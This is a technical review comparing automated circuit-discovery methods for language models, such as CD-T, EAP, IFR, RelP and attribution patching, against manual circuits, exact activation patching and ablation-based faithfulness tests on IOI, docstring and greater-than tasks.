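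In total, 16 of the 26 heads match, or 17 counting head 2.2. The match is complete for the name movers and negative name movers, which act directly on the output, and less complete for heads further from the output. EAP's scores follow a similar pattern.

When Hsu and colleagues looked for the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads, they found 5.10 instead of 6.9. They report two induction heads in common with Wang and colleagues but list three. Missing 6.9 matters because it is in the 13-head circuit that comes closest to the full model's score, while 5.8 and 5.9 are not. At the next stage, head 3.0 was so prominent that it mostly obscured the other duplicate-token heads, even after Hsu and colleagues adjusted the scores for differences between layers. A cutoff that suits 3.0 would therefore miss 0.1 and 0.10. At two stages, they also found high-scoring heads that are not in the manual circuit.

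Scores varied substantially in size between heatmaps, and Hsu and colleagues had no way to put them on a common scale. A score for a previous-token head therefore can't be compared directly with one for a name mover, which makes it hard to choose a single cutoff for the whole circuit. Hsu and colleagues tried tracing relevance to the heads' queries, keys and values instead of their outputs, but the heatmaps looked much the same.

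This walk-through is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hsu and colleagues did not use their automatic algorithm and partly followed Wang and colleagues' analysis to decide which token positions to search. In the second round, they looked only for heads that affect the name movers at the last token, whereas the automatic search would have targeted every head selected in the first round, including the negative and backup name movers. In the third round, they looked only at the second "John", where Wang and colleagues had found the induction heads.

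The walk-through therefore shows that CD-T and path patching mostly pick out the same heads when researchers search the same places in the same order, but it doesn't show that CD-T could have found the seven classes without the earlier work. Hsu and colleagues fairly describe the agreement as "significant but not perfect".

### Docstring as a count

For the docstring task, Hsu and colleagues list the heads in CD-T's circuit, so readers can check its overlap with the manual circuit. The list has ten entries, but head 1.4 appears twice, leaving nine distinct heads: 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6.

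| Manual circuit | Heads in it | Found by CD-T | Missed | Extra heads in CD-T's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 8 | 5 | 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 1.0, 2.3 |
| Augmented | 11 | 8 | 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 | 0.0 |

The augmented circuit adds three heads that Heimersheim and Janiak found to improve the model's accuracy but left out of their official list. CD-T found all three. Picking nine of the 32 heads at random would match 2.3 of the eight official heads on average, and five or more about 2% of the time. It would match at least eight of the 11 augmented heads about once in 8,000 tries. The overlap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and three of the four apparent false positives are probably heads that the official list should have included.

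The second 1.4 may be a misprint for another head, because Hsu and colleagues report that the docstring circuit contains 31.3% of the model's nodes, which is ten of 32 heads. The official count would rise to six of eight if the intended head were 0.2, 0.4 or 2.0.

CD-T probably missed heads 0.2 and 0.4 for the same reason that patching with random names misses them. The heads' outputs hardly depend on the names, so they differ little from the average that CD-T subtracts.

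CD-T misses head 2.0, possibly because this head supplies information only to the keys of heads 3.0 and 3.6, and CD-T does not attribute to a source any change in attention it makes through the keys alone. Head 1.4, which supplies both keys and queries, does appear in CD-T's circuit. This is consistent with the explanation, but one missed head is too little to confirm it.

Hsu and colleagues ran the search only on docstring prompts that the model completes correctly, which it does 60% to 65% of the time. The circuit therefore describes how the model succeeds on the task, and different heads could matter when it fails.

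### IFR finds the known heads and many others

Ferrando and Voita compared the heads most often active in IFR's routes with the manual circuits, but did not calculate an AUC for IFR. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes consist largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found. Several heads outside the manual circuit are active on almost every prompt.

These extra heads mostly disappear when Ferrando and Voita subtract each head's frequency on sentences with three different names. They conclude that the extra heads are generic ones that the model uses for both kinds of sentence.

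The subtraction also removes heads that belong in the manual circuit. Ferrando and Voita find that previous-token heads are about equally important on both kinds of sentence, so they are not specific to IOI. But Wang and colleagues include two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, because the induction heads depend on them.

Both findings can be right, because frequency measures whether a head contributes, while patching tests whether the content of its contribution matters. Head 4.11 may be just as active on "When Alice and Bob went to the store" as on the sentence about Mary and John, but it copies information about "Bob" in the first and "John" in the second, and only "John" appears again later. Patching swaps this content and so detects the head, while subtracting the frequencies removes it.

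IFR's breadth is a fault if the goal is to match a manual circuit, because every generic head it recovers is a false positive. Ferrando and Voita see the breadth as an advantage, because patching can only find what differs between two prompts. Patching misses a head that does the same necessary work on both prompts, however much the prediction depends on it.

### Does the contrast year end in 01 or 00?

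The disagreement is sharper on the greater-than task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien patched with sentences in which the start year ends in 01, which Conmy and colleagues describe as having no bias against particular two-digit completions. Ferrando and Voita ran IFR on the same kind of sentence and found that all the heads important for the original task were important there too. They argue that this is expected, because choosing a year after 1701 still requires a comparison to rule out 1700.

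When Ferrando and Voita switched to years ending in 00, the heads known from the greater-than circuit became less important. They take this as evidence that patching is fragile, since its result depends on a template that a person chose.

IFR's result with 01 doesn't contradict the manual circuit, although Ferrando and Voita say that it does. They changed the contrast for IFR but did not repeat the patching with 00. Patching with 01 can work even if the same heads are active on both prompts. A head that carries "32" to the end of the sentence will carry "01" when the start year changes, and patching in "01" makes the model favour years that are too early. The head is equally active on both prompts but carries different content, as with the previous-token heads in IOI.

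The change from 01 to 00 is also hard to interpret. Two of the hundred possible endings are wrong when the start year is 01, and only one is wrong when it is 00, so the comparison is almost equally trivial in both cases. Years ending in 00 are round numbers that often stand for a whole century, so the model may process them differently for reasons unrelated to the comparison.

Ferrando and Voita's broader point is still sound, since Conmy and colleagues also found that the methods they tested, including ACDC, are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. But IFR has the same problem once it subtracts a contrast.

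### Path patching and IFR on two languages

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, used both IFR and path patching to compare how models handle English and Chinese. They chose IFR partly because path patching needs carefully matched pairs of prompts, which they could not construct in Chinese for one of their tasks. They report that the two methods mostly led to the same conclusions, but that IFR tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

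Their IOI experiment gives a rough idea of how much of IFR's output is generic. They ran IFR on 50 English and 50 Chinese IOI prompts in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, and recorded how often each head was active. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English past-tense task, and the correlation was still 0.48. Many of the heads shared with the control were also active on Chinese IOI, so they suspect that these heads are important for a wide range of tasks. Measuring the overlap between IFR's heads and a manual circuit therefore requires a similar control.

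Path patching of the same model gave highly similar circuits for English and Chinese, with the same classes of head that Wang and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the path patching on GPT-2 small and found a circuit like the original, including the negative name movers. This makes the IOI reference more trustworthy, although the repeat used the same method and would miss whatever that method misses.

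The past-tense task shows a limit of methods that compare contrasting prompts. The English prompts have the form "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", where the next word should be "visited", and each is paired with a prompt that reverses the tenses. Chinese has no such pairs because its verbs don't change with tense. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2-0.5B, which handles both languages, and path patching on the English prompts identified heads 19.4 and 19.5 as the most influential. These heads favour past-tense words in general. Consistent with this, IFR found that 19.4 was often active in English but not in Chinese.

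The past-tense heads don't choose the verb. To find the heads that do, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each head's output raises the scores of the target verbs. They identified 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13, which they call copy heads. In the IFR results, 21.3 was active at a similarly high rate in both languages. Path patching also detected the copy heads but ranked them below the past-tense heads, presumably because both prompts in a pair contain the same verb and differ only in its tense.

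Zhang and colleagues then set each group's output to zero:

| Heads removed | Correct English past-tense verb | English present-tense verb | Correct Chinese verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | about the same rank | up 83 places | up 5 places |
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | down 142 places | down 221 places | down 202 places |

The numbers are average changes in the word's rank among the model's predictions. Removing the heads that path patching ranked highest had little effect on the rank of the right answer, while removing the copy heads had a large effect. The gap is large even considering that zero ablation is a crude test that can exaggerate the damage, and that removing three heads is likely to do more harm than removing two.

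Neither ranking is wrong. With these prompts, path patching tests why the model says "visited" rather than "visit", whereas the copy heads help explain why it says "visited" rather than some other verb. Using a different verb in the corrupted prompt would probably have put the copy heads at the top. Anyone who judges IFR by a manual circuit should therefore check what the patching held constant before counting an extra head as a mistake.

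## Comparing importance scores with activation patching

Researchers can also check a fast method without a hand-drawn circuit. They patch every component exactly, one at a time, and see how closely the fast method's scores follow the measured effects. This check also works on behaviours that nobody has traced by hand.

The result is a scatter plot with one point per component. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, from −1 to 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other explains. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the scores' ranks. A method that doubled every effect would still have a Pearson correlation of 1 with activation patching, so researchers also look at the slope of the line.

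Checking importance scores against activation patching requires the same computation that the fast methods are meant to avoid. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one needs its own forward pass. Most results therefore come from small models, coarse components or a few prompts.

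### EAP on the docstring task

Syed and colleagues ran the check on the edges of the four-layer docstring model and found an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they conclude that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two sets' spreads. Here that ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1, so EAP's scores vary about as much as the exact ones, and any loose correlation between them would give a slope well below 1. Fitting the line the other way round would give a slope of 0.27/0.531 = 0.51, which would suggest that EAP halves the effects. The evidence for overestimates is stronger for the outlying edges, where Syed and colleagues traced the whole curve from the clean value to the corrupted one.

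EAP can still recover circuits with such inaccurate scores because recovery depends only on order. Here are six edges with invented scores:

| Edge | Exact effect | EAP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is only 0.40 and R² is 0.16, mostly because of edge C. But if the circuit consists of A, B and C, EAP ranks all three above the other edges and gets a perfect AUC. Syed and colleagues' IOI scores look somewhat like this, with edges in the manual circuit spread further from zero than the others. The low R² still matters to someone who wants to know which of A, B and C is most important.

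### RelP and attribution patching on eight models

Jafari and colleagues ran the check on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. The corrupted prompt in each pair swaps the two names, and the metric is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. They compared exact patching with attribution patching and RelP (which swaps the gradient for a relevance coefficient) at three sites: the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. These are the Pearson correlations with exact patching, where AtP stands for attribution patching:

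| Model | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
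| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small, the model and component type that most circuit research has studied. RelP's largest gains are on MLP outputs, where the average correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.93. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956.

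RelP does much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. Its correlations with the exact effects are between 0.55 and 0.62, so a linear fit accounts for only 30% to 39% of the variation in those effects. Jafari and colleagues applied the same rules to Qwen2-0.5B and got correlations above 0.92, so the choice of rules can't be the whole explanation. The test included only one model of that size, so it is hard to tell whether RelP gets worse with scale or has a problem specific to this model.

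### Where attribution patching goes wrong

Jafari and colleagues take their explanation from Nanda. In the residual stream, the patch is large and layer normalisation makes the linear estimate inaccurate. The estimate also does badly at the first MLP. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, and Nanda thinks that the first MLP separates these two roles. Later layers use its output in place of the token's own vector, which makes it an "extended embedding". There are only about 50,000 tokens, so the space between two of them may not mean anything to the model, and a slope measured at "John" is a poor guide to the effect of switching to "Mary".

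RelP's results cast some doubt on the second explanation. RelP also multiplies the jump from one name to the other by a coefficient from the clean prompt, so it should fail too if a linear estimate could not work across that jump. Yet its scores on GPT-2 small's MLP outputs have a correlation of 0.992 with activation patching. The problem more likely lies in how the later layers respond, since that is where RelP's rules differ from the gradient.

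Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They measured how sharply the output curves as a component changes, and compared this with the curvature of the component's own activation function. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the component's own curvature left errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

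Their alternative adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, computed through the whole network. If δ is the change in the activation, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. It costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the error on Llama 3.1 8B fell by up to 82%. They also use the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate as a warning sign: when it is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

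A few components cause most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which the four worst components account for 80% of the error, and the same components have large errors across prompts. This helps explain how a correlation can fall to 0.006, since a few extreme points can lower it sharply even when the rest fit well. It also means that some exact measurements can correct many estimates. The paper's method patches a sample of components exactly, adds their median error to the estimates for the others, and uses the rest of the budget to check the largest estimates exactly. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates.

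RelP improves on attribution patching less for attention outputs because attribution patching already does well there, with a correlation above 0.93 in five of the eight models. RelP helps much more in GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B, where attribution patching does badly. The lack of a special attention rule in this test may also limit the gain.

### What a high correlation can hide

The Pearson correlation depends mostly on the components with the largest effects. On an IOI prompt, exact patching gives large effects at a few positions, such as the second "John" and the last token, and almost nothing elsewhere. A method that gets those few right will have a high correlation even if it misorders the small effects. The heads that a circuit researcher is unsure about usually have small effects.

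*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models (models that score the answers of other models). For one model, it reports a Pearson correlation of 0.42 between contribution scores and patching effects, but a Spearman correlation of 0.125, which could easily have been due to chance. The plot had only 64 points, and a single extreme component could move the Pearson value a lot. Jafari and colleagues report no Spearman correlations.

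Adding up the scores over a vector's entries can also hide errors in the individual scores. If a method gives one neuron in an MLP a score of +5 and another −5, when the true effect of each is zero, the total for the layer is still correct. Jafari and colleagues add up the scores in this way, which is right for patching a whole vector, but a correlation of 0.99 for MLP outputs doesn't show that RelP's scores for single neurons are right. Errors in the scores of heads could cancel in the same way if one score covers a whole attention layer. For example, layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover, 10.0, and a negative name mover, 10.7.

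The result for one model may not hold for another, either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.946 and 0.972 in GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 and 0.097 in π0.5, where neither was distinguishable from zero. Anyone who uses a fast method on a new model should therefore check it by patching at least a sample of components exactly.

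### Important components that get a score near zero

Kramár and colleagues care more about missed components than about the overall correlation, because they use attribution patching as a filter and then run activation patching on only the highest-scoring components. The second step removes false positives, but an important component with a score near zero is never tested. They found two common causes of these false negatives.

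One cause is saturated attention, where the gradient is close to zero. This can also make EAP miss an edge into a head's query. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the scores. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, the two parts no longer cancel.

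The method with both fixes is called AtP\*. In Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest exact effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it. AtP\* did only somewhat worse on two unrelated texts than on carefully matched prompts. The fix for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt.

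AtP\* can still miss components, so they also devised a test for those it scores low. The test patches random subsets of these components and compares the average effect with and without each one, which gives an upper limit on the size of any effect AtP\* missed. Their study complements the correlations in Jafari and colleagues' table because it tests how well attribution patching ranks components, not whether its effect sizes are right.

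### Limits of exact patching as a reference

All these comparisons count a disagreement with exact patching as an error, but exact patching of one component at a time can itself miss redundant components. Nanda calls redundancy parallel when several heads do the same job at once, like the two interchangeable heads in Conmy and colleagues' toy model, and serial when a later head takes over from a failed one, like the backup name movers in IOI. In both cases, patching a single head may show almost no effect.

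A fast method can therefore score worse because it detects a real effect. Nanda observes that attribution patching tends to flag IOI's backup heads. These heads respond to a patch very nonlinearly, and their response largely cancels over the full step from one prompt to the other, so exact patching shows little effect. Attribution patching uses the slope at the starting point, which is still large. Nanda regards flagging these heads as an advantage if the aim is to find candidates for further study, although it counts as an error when the methods are compared by correlation.

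Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that when later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one, their reference underestimates the earlier component's importance, and that in the worst case this produces false negatives that their measurements can't detect. Averaging over prompts can also hide important components. For example, they saw components that responded only to one particular name, and an average over many names makes these look unimportant.

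Activation patching can also give more than one exact answer, depending on how it is set up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) describes many variants, with little consensus on which metric or type of corruption to use. The direction of patching matters as well. Jafari and colleagues patched corrupted activations into the clean run, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP to estimate the effect of patching in the opposite direction, so the correlations above don't directly support that use.

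### CD-T, IFR and contribution scores

Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with manual circuits, and Ferrando and Voita did the same for IFR. Neither group appears to have correlated its scores with exact patching effects component by component, and no later study seems to have done so for either method. The high correlations for RelP are not evidence about CD-T or IFR.

The comparison would be awkward to set up because IFR's scores are unsigned shares of the residual stream, while patching effects are signed changes in a metric. After its first round, CD-T scores a head's influence on other heads, so those scores would need to be compared with path patching to the same heads.

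The closest published test is in *reward-lens*. Its contribution score measures how much each layer's attention or MLP output adds directly to the model's final reward. In one reward model, the three largest contributions came from the last three MLPs (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward). The three largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs and the first attention layer (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09). The late MLPs had almost no effect when patched.

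This test used only one pair of answers for each quality that the model scores, so the exact figures may not generalise. But the pattern is what one would expect, because changing the first MLP's output can affect every later layer, even if that output adds little to the reward directly. CD-T might agree with patching better than these scores do, because it follows a head's contribution through the layers in between as well as straight to the output.

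## Testing the circuits by ablation

The group of components in a circuit is supposed to be able to do the task without the rest of the model. Patching components one at a time cannot test this claim. Researchers test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. This test doesn't need a manually found circuit as a reference, but its result depends on how the researchers ablate, what they leave running and how they average over prompts.

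### Faithfulness and completeness

Hsu and colleagues measure a circuit with

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the task metric averaged over the prompts, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every candidate component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model. A score of 1 means that its average equals the full model's.

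Completeness applies the same formula to what remains after the circuit itself is gone:

completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Despite the name, a good circuit has a completeness close to 0, because the rest of the model should fail without it.

Suppose that either of two heads is enough for a logit difference of 4, and that removing both reduces it to 0. A circuit with only one of the heads has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because the rest of the model contains the other head and still scores 4. A circuit with both heads has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Faithfulness alone therefore can't show that a method missed a backup head, which ACDC tends to delete. Jafari and colleagues and Arora and colleagues report both scores, while Hsu and colleagues report only faithfulness.

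Other papers define faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues' 87% for the manual IOI circuit is m(C) divided by m(M), with no baseline subtracted. Some papers instead measure a distance between the circuit and the model, so lower is better. Faithfulness scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### The docstring scores

Hsu and colleagues give the average logit difference for each docstring circuit, and the share of prompts on which it guesses the right argument name. The faithfulness column follows from the formula:

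| Heads left running | Number of heads | Average logit difference | Faithfulness | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32 | 3.661 | 1 | 100% |
| Augmented manual circuit | 11 | 3.524 | 0.98 | 66% |
| CD-T's circuit | 9 or 10 | 3.235 | 0.93 | 57% |
| Official manual circuit | 8 | 2.884 | 0.87 | 54% |
| None | 0 | −2.095 | 0 | 0% |

For CD-T's circuit the calculation is

(3.235 + 2.095) / (3.661 + 2.095) = 5.330 / 5.756 = 0.93.

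Without the baseline it would be 3.235/3.661 = 0.88, so subtracting the baseline makes the circuit look somewhat better. (The count of 9 or 10 heads reflects the duplicate in CD-T's published list.)

Hsu and colleagues kept only the prompts that the full model completes correctly. On those prompts, CD-T's circuit keeps 93% of the score but gets 43% of the answers wrong.

One possible reason is that the average hides large differences between prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.66 on each of ten prompts, while the circuit has 7 on six of them and −2.4 on the other four. The circuit's average is 3.24, almost the same as CD-T's, yet it prefers a wrong name on four prompts. The gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's also averages 4.4 per prompt, which is larger than the model's logit difference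 itself.

The other possible reason is that the two columns test different things. The logit difference compares the right name only with the other argument names in the function's definition, whereas a guess may count as correct only if the right name beats every token in the vocabulary. The 0% in the last row suggests this, because picking at random among the argument names would be right about one time in six. If so, the circuit may often rank the right name above the other argument names but rank a token that isn't an argument name highest.

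Both effects could be present, and the published averages can't separate them. Either way, a circuit with a faithfulness near 1 may still make different predictions from the model.

The table is also weak evidence that CD-T's circuit is better than the official manual one. Faithfulness rises with the number of heads, and CD-T's circuit has one or two more. The gap in correct guesses is three percentage points, or about three prompts if the evaluation used 100, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

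### An impossible baseline for greater-than

The corresponding table for greater-than also has −2.095 in the row with all heads ablated, but its metric is a difference between two total probabilities, which cannot be lower than −1. Someone probably copied the row from the docstring table, where a logit difference of −2.095 is possible.

The error changes the faithfulness values but not which circuit scores higher, since faithfulness rises with m(C) whatever the baseline. The full model scores 0.817, and CD-T's eight heads score 0.761. The faithfulness of CD-T's circuit would be 0.98 with the printed baseline, and between 0.93 and 0.97 with any baseline between 0 and −1.

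The manual heads score 0.768, slightly more than CD-T's. The manual list that Hsu and colleagues used also has eight heads. The guess rates are also close to the model's 99.2%, at 98.9% for the manual heads and 98.1% for CD-T's. Greater-than has many right answers, so a circuit can shift probability between years and still guess a valid one. A given average score therefore predicts the circuit's guesses more reliably on greater-than than on docstring, where only one name is right.

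### How many heads does it take to reach 1?

Hsu and colleagues also measured faithfulness for circuits of every size. For both CD-T and EAP, they ranked the heads by importance and added them one at a time in that order, ablating all the others. For comparison, they also added heads in random order. CD-T's circuits reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP's on all three tasks. Manual circuits were more faithful than those from either method at the same size, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign that automatic methods can still improve.

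The curves use CD-T's ranking from before the pruning loop, so they test its scores rather than the finished circuits. This makes the comparison with EAP fairer, since EAP has no such loop, but the curves don't show how much the pruning helps.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some heads push towards the right answer and others push against it, so a circuit that leaves out opposing heads can beat the full model. Suppose that the helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 2.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with no opposing heads has a faithfulness of 6/3.5 ≈ 1.7 if it includes all the helpful heads, and a faithfulness of 1 if it includes just over half of their contribution.

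A curve can therefore pass through 1 on its way up, at a point where the circuit has the right total but lacks many of the model's working parts. The first time a curve reaches 1 is a poor measure of whether the circuit works like the model. A method that finds opposing heads early, as CD-T does, may even reach 1 later for that reason. CD-T's lead over EAP is more impressive in that light, but the size of the lead still says little about how closely either circuit follows the model on a single prompt. (The choice of baseline doesn't matter here, because faithfulness is 1 exactly when the circuit's average equals the model's.)

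### The missing comparison with ACDC

Hsu and colleagues left ACDC out of the curves because, they say, it would take hours to compute the importance of each node. They still claim in the abstract that CD-T matches the model with fewer nodes than "the baselines", but the only baselines in this experiment were EAP and random selection.

Hsu and colleagues had already run ACDC at a range of thresholds to calculate its ROC AUC, so they could have measured the faithfulness of each resulting circuit with one more ablated run.

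*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ACDC, EAP and its own method, Edge Pruning. Edge Pruning gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, which blends the edge's corrupted and clean values. It tunes these numbers by gradient descent to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's while bringing as many edges as possible to 0, then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

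They measured faithfulness as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, so errors on different prompts can't cancel out. They searched for each circuit on one set of prompts and tested it on another, using 200 prompts to search and 36,084 to test for IOI, and 150 to search and 12,240 to test for greater-than.

Edge Pruning did much better than ACDC and EAP on greater-than and on IOI with 30 sentence templates. On that version of IOI, its circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. On IOI with a single template, and on a task about choosing "he" or "she", it did about as well as the others for larger circuits and better for very small ones.

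ACDC and EAP therefore both keep edges that a better search can remove, and beating EAP isn't a demanding test. The margin also grew when the prompts became more varied, which suggests that results from one or two templates make the older methods look better than they are. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't include CD-T, and their circuits consist of edges rather than heads, so their results can't show how CD-T would compare with ACDC.

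### Beating random circuits

A circuit could have a high score just because many circuits of its size do. Hsu and colleagues checked this with a test from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The test compares the circuit with randomly chosen ones:

1. Choose a size, such as 60% of the model, and draw random circuits of that size.
2. Count how often the circuit under test is closer to the full model than a random one.
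3. Choose a target rate *q*\*, and calculate how likely a count at least this high would be if the true rate were only *q*\*.
4. If that probability is below 5%, conclude that the circuit beats random circuits more often than *q*\*.

Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and set *q*\* to 90%. A circuit then has to win at least 96 of the 100 comparisons, because one with a true win rate of 90% would win 95 or more almost 6% of the time.

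Hsu and colleagues set *q*\* to 80% and report that CD-T's best circuits beat random circuits much larger than themselves:

| Task | CD-T circuit's share of the nodes | Size of the random circuits it still beats |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.4% | up to about 60% of the model |
| Greater-than | 5.5% | up to about 60% of the model |
| Docstring | 31.3% | up to about 80% of the model |

The abstract describes these circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones. This means that the circuit is more faithful than the random one in at least 80% of the comparisons, not that its score is 80% higher.

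The circuit sizes are in different units because the IOI circuit consists of heads at particular token positions, while the other two consist of whole heads. In a 14-token prompt, 0.4% of the head-position pairs is about eight pairs, while Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit covers 1.1%. The greater-than circuit has eight of 144 heads, and the docstring circuit has ten of 32.

The sample is too small to support the 80% figure. Hsu and colleagues say they repeated the random sampling ten times, which presumably means ten random circuits of each size. A circuit with a true win rate of 80% would win all ten comparisons about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107), so even ten wins would miss the 5% cutoff. At that cutoff, ten wins would support a rate of about 74%, and eight would support only about 49%. Supporting 80% would require at least fourteen random circuits, and the extra runs would have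 taken little compute.

It is still very likely that CD-T's circuits didn't perform well by chance, because random circuits rarely do. If a task needs eight particular heads, a random 60% of the model's heads will include all eight less than 2% of the time (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). Any method that finds the main heads should pass this test, probably including EAP and ACDC, which Hsu and colleagues didn't test this way. The test can rule out a useless circuit but is a poor way to choose between good methods.

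Hsu and colleagues also picked the most faithful CD-T circuit for each task from circuits with different levels of detail. Because the test also measures faithfulness, this gives the CD-T circuit a small advantage over the random circuits, which are not picked as the best of several.

### The manual circuits under stricter tests

Shi and colleagues ran their tests on the manual circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, but the docstring circuit beat only those with 30%. These figures aren't comparable with CD-T's, because these circuits consist of edges and the target rate is higher.

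They also devised three tests that compare a circuit with an ideal one:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allow anything from 40% to 60%. The manual circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring all fail. This test catches a circuit that falls consistently short of the model even when the average gap is small.
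- **Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores. All three circuits fail, so the rest of the model still holds information about the task. This is a stricter relative of completeness.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit. The docstring circuit passes, and the other two fail. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

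Two circuits that researchers wrote directly into small models passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. A manual circuit that fails them can still be useful, but there is less reason to treat it as the target that CD-T, EAP or ACDC should recover.

When Shi and colleagues tested completeness on IOI and greater-than, replacing every activation in the model with its corrupted value did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen with zero ablation. The likely reason is that a fully corrupted model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt, while a partly corrupted one mixes signals from two prompts and can end up further from the original behavior. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

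### What CD-T's test leaves out

CD-T and the ablation test both use the heads' mean outputs over the reference set as their baseline, so the test removes exactly the part of each head's output that CD-T ranked.

Matching the two is sensible for finding the best circuit under mean ablation, but it isn't neutral in a comparison with EAP. EAP estimates the effect of switching from a clean prompt to a corrupted one, not of replacing the clean activation with an average. If Hsu and colleagues ran EAP on prompt pairs, as its design assumes, some of CD-T's lead could come from this match. A fairer test would score both methods under mean ablation and again under resample ablation.

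Hsu and colleagues varied the type of ablation only for CD-T. They built circuits with both zero and mean ablation. Mean ablation tended to give higher faithfulness on greater-than and docstring, while the two differed little on IOI. They give the usual explanation that mean ablation preserves the general setting of the task and zero ablation destroys it. CD-T therefore has no single faithfulness value on greater-than or docstring.

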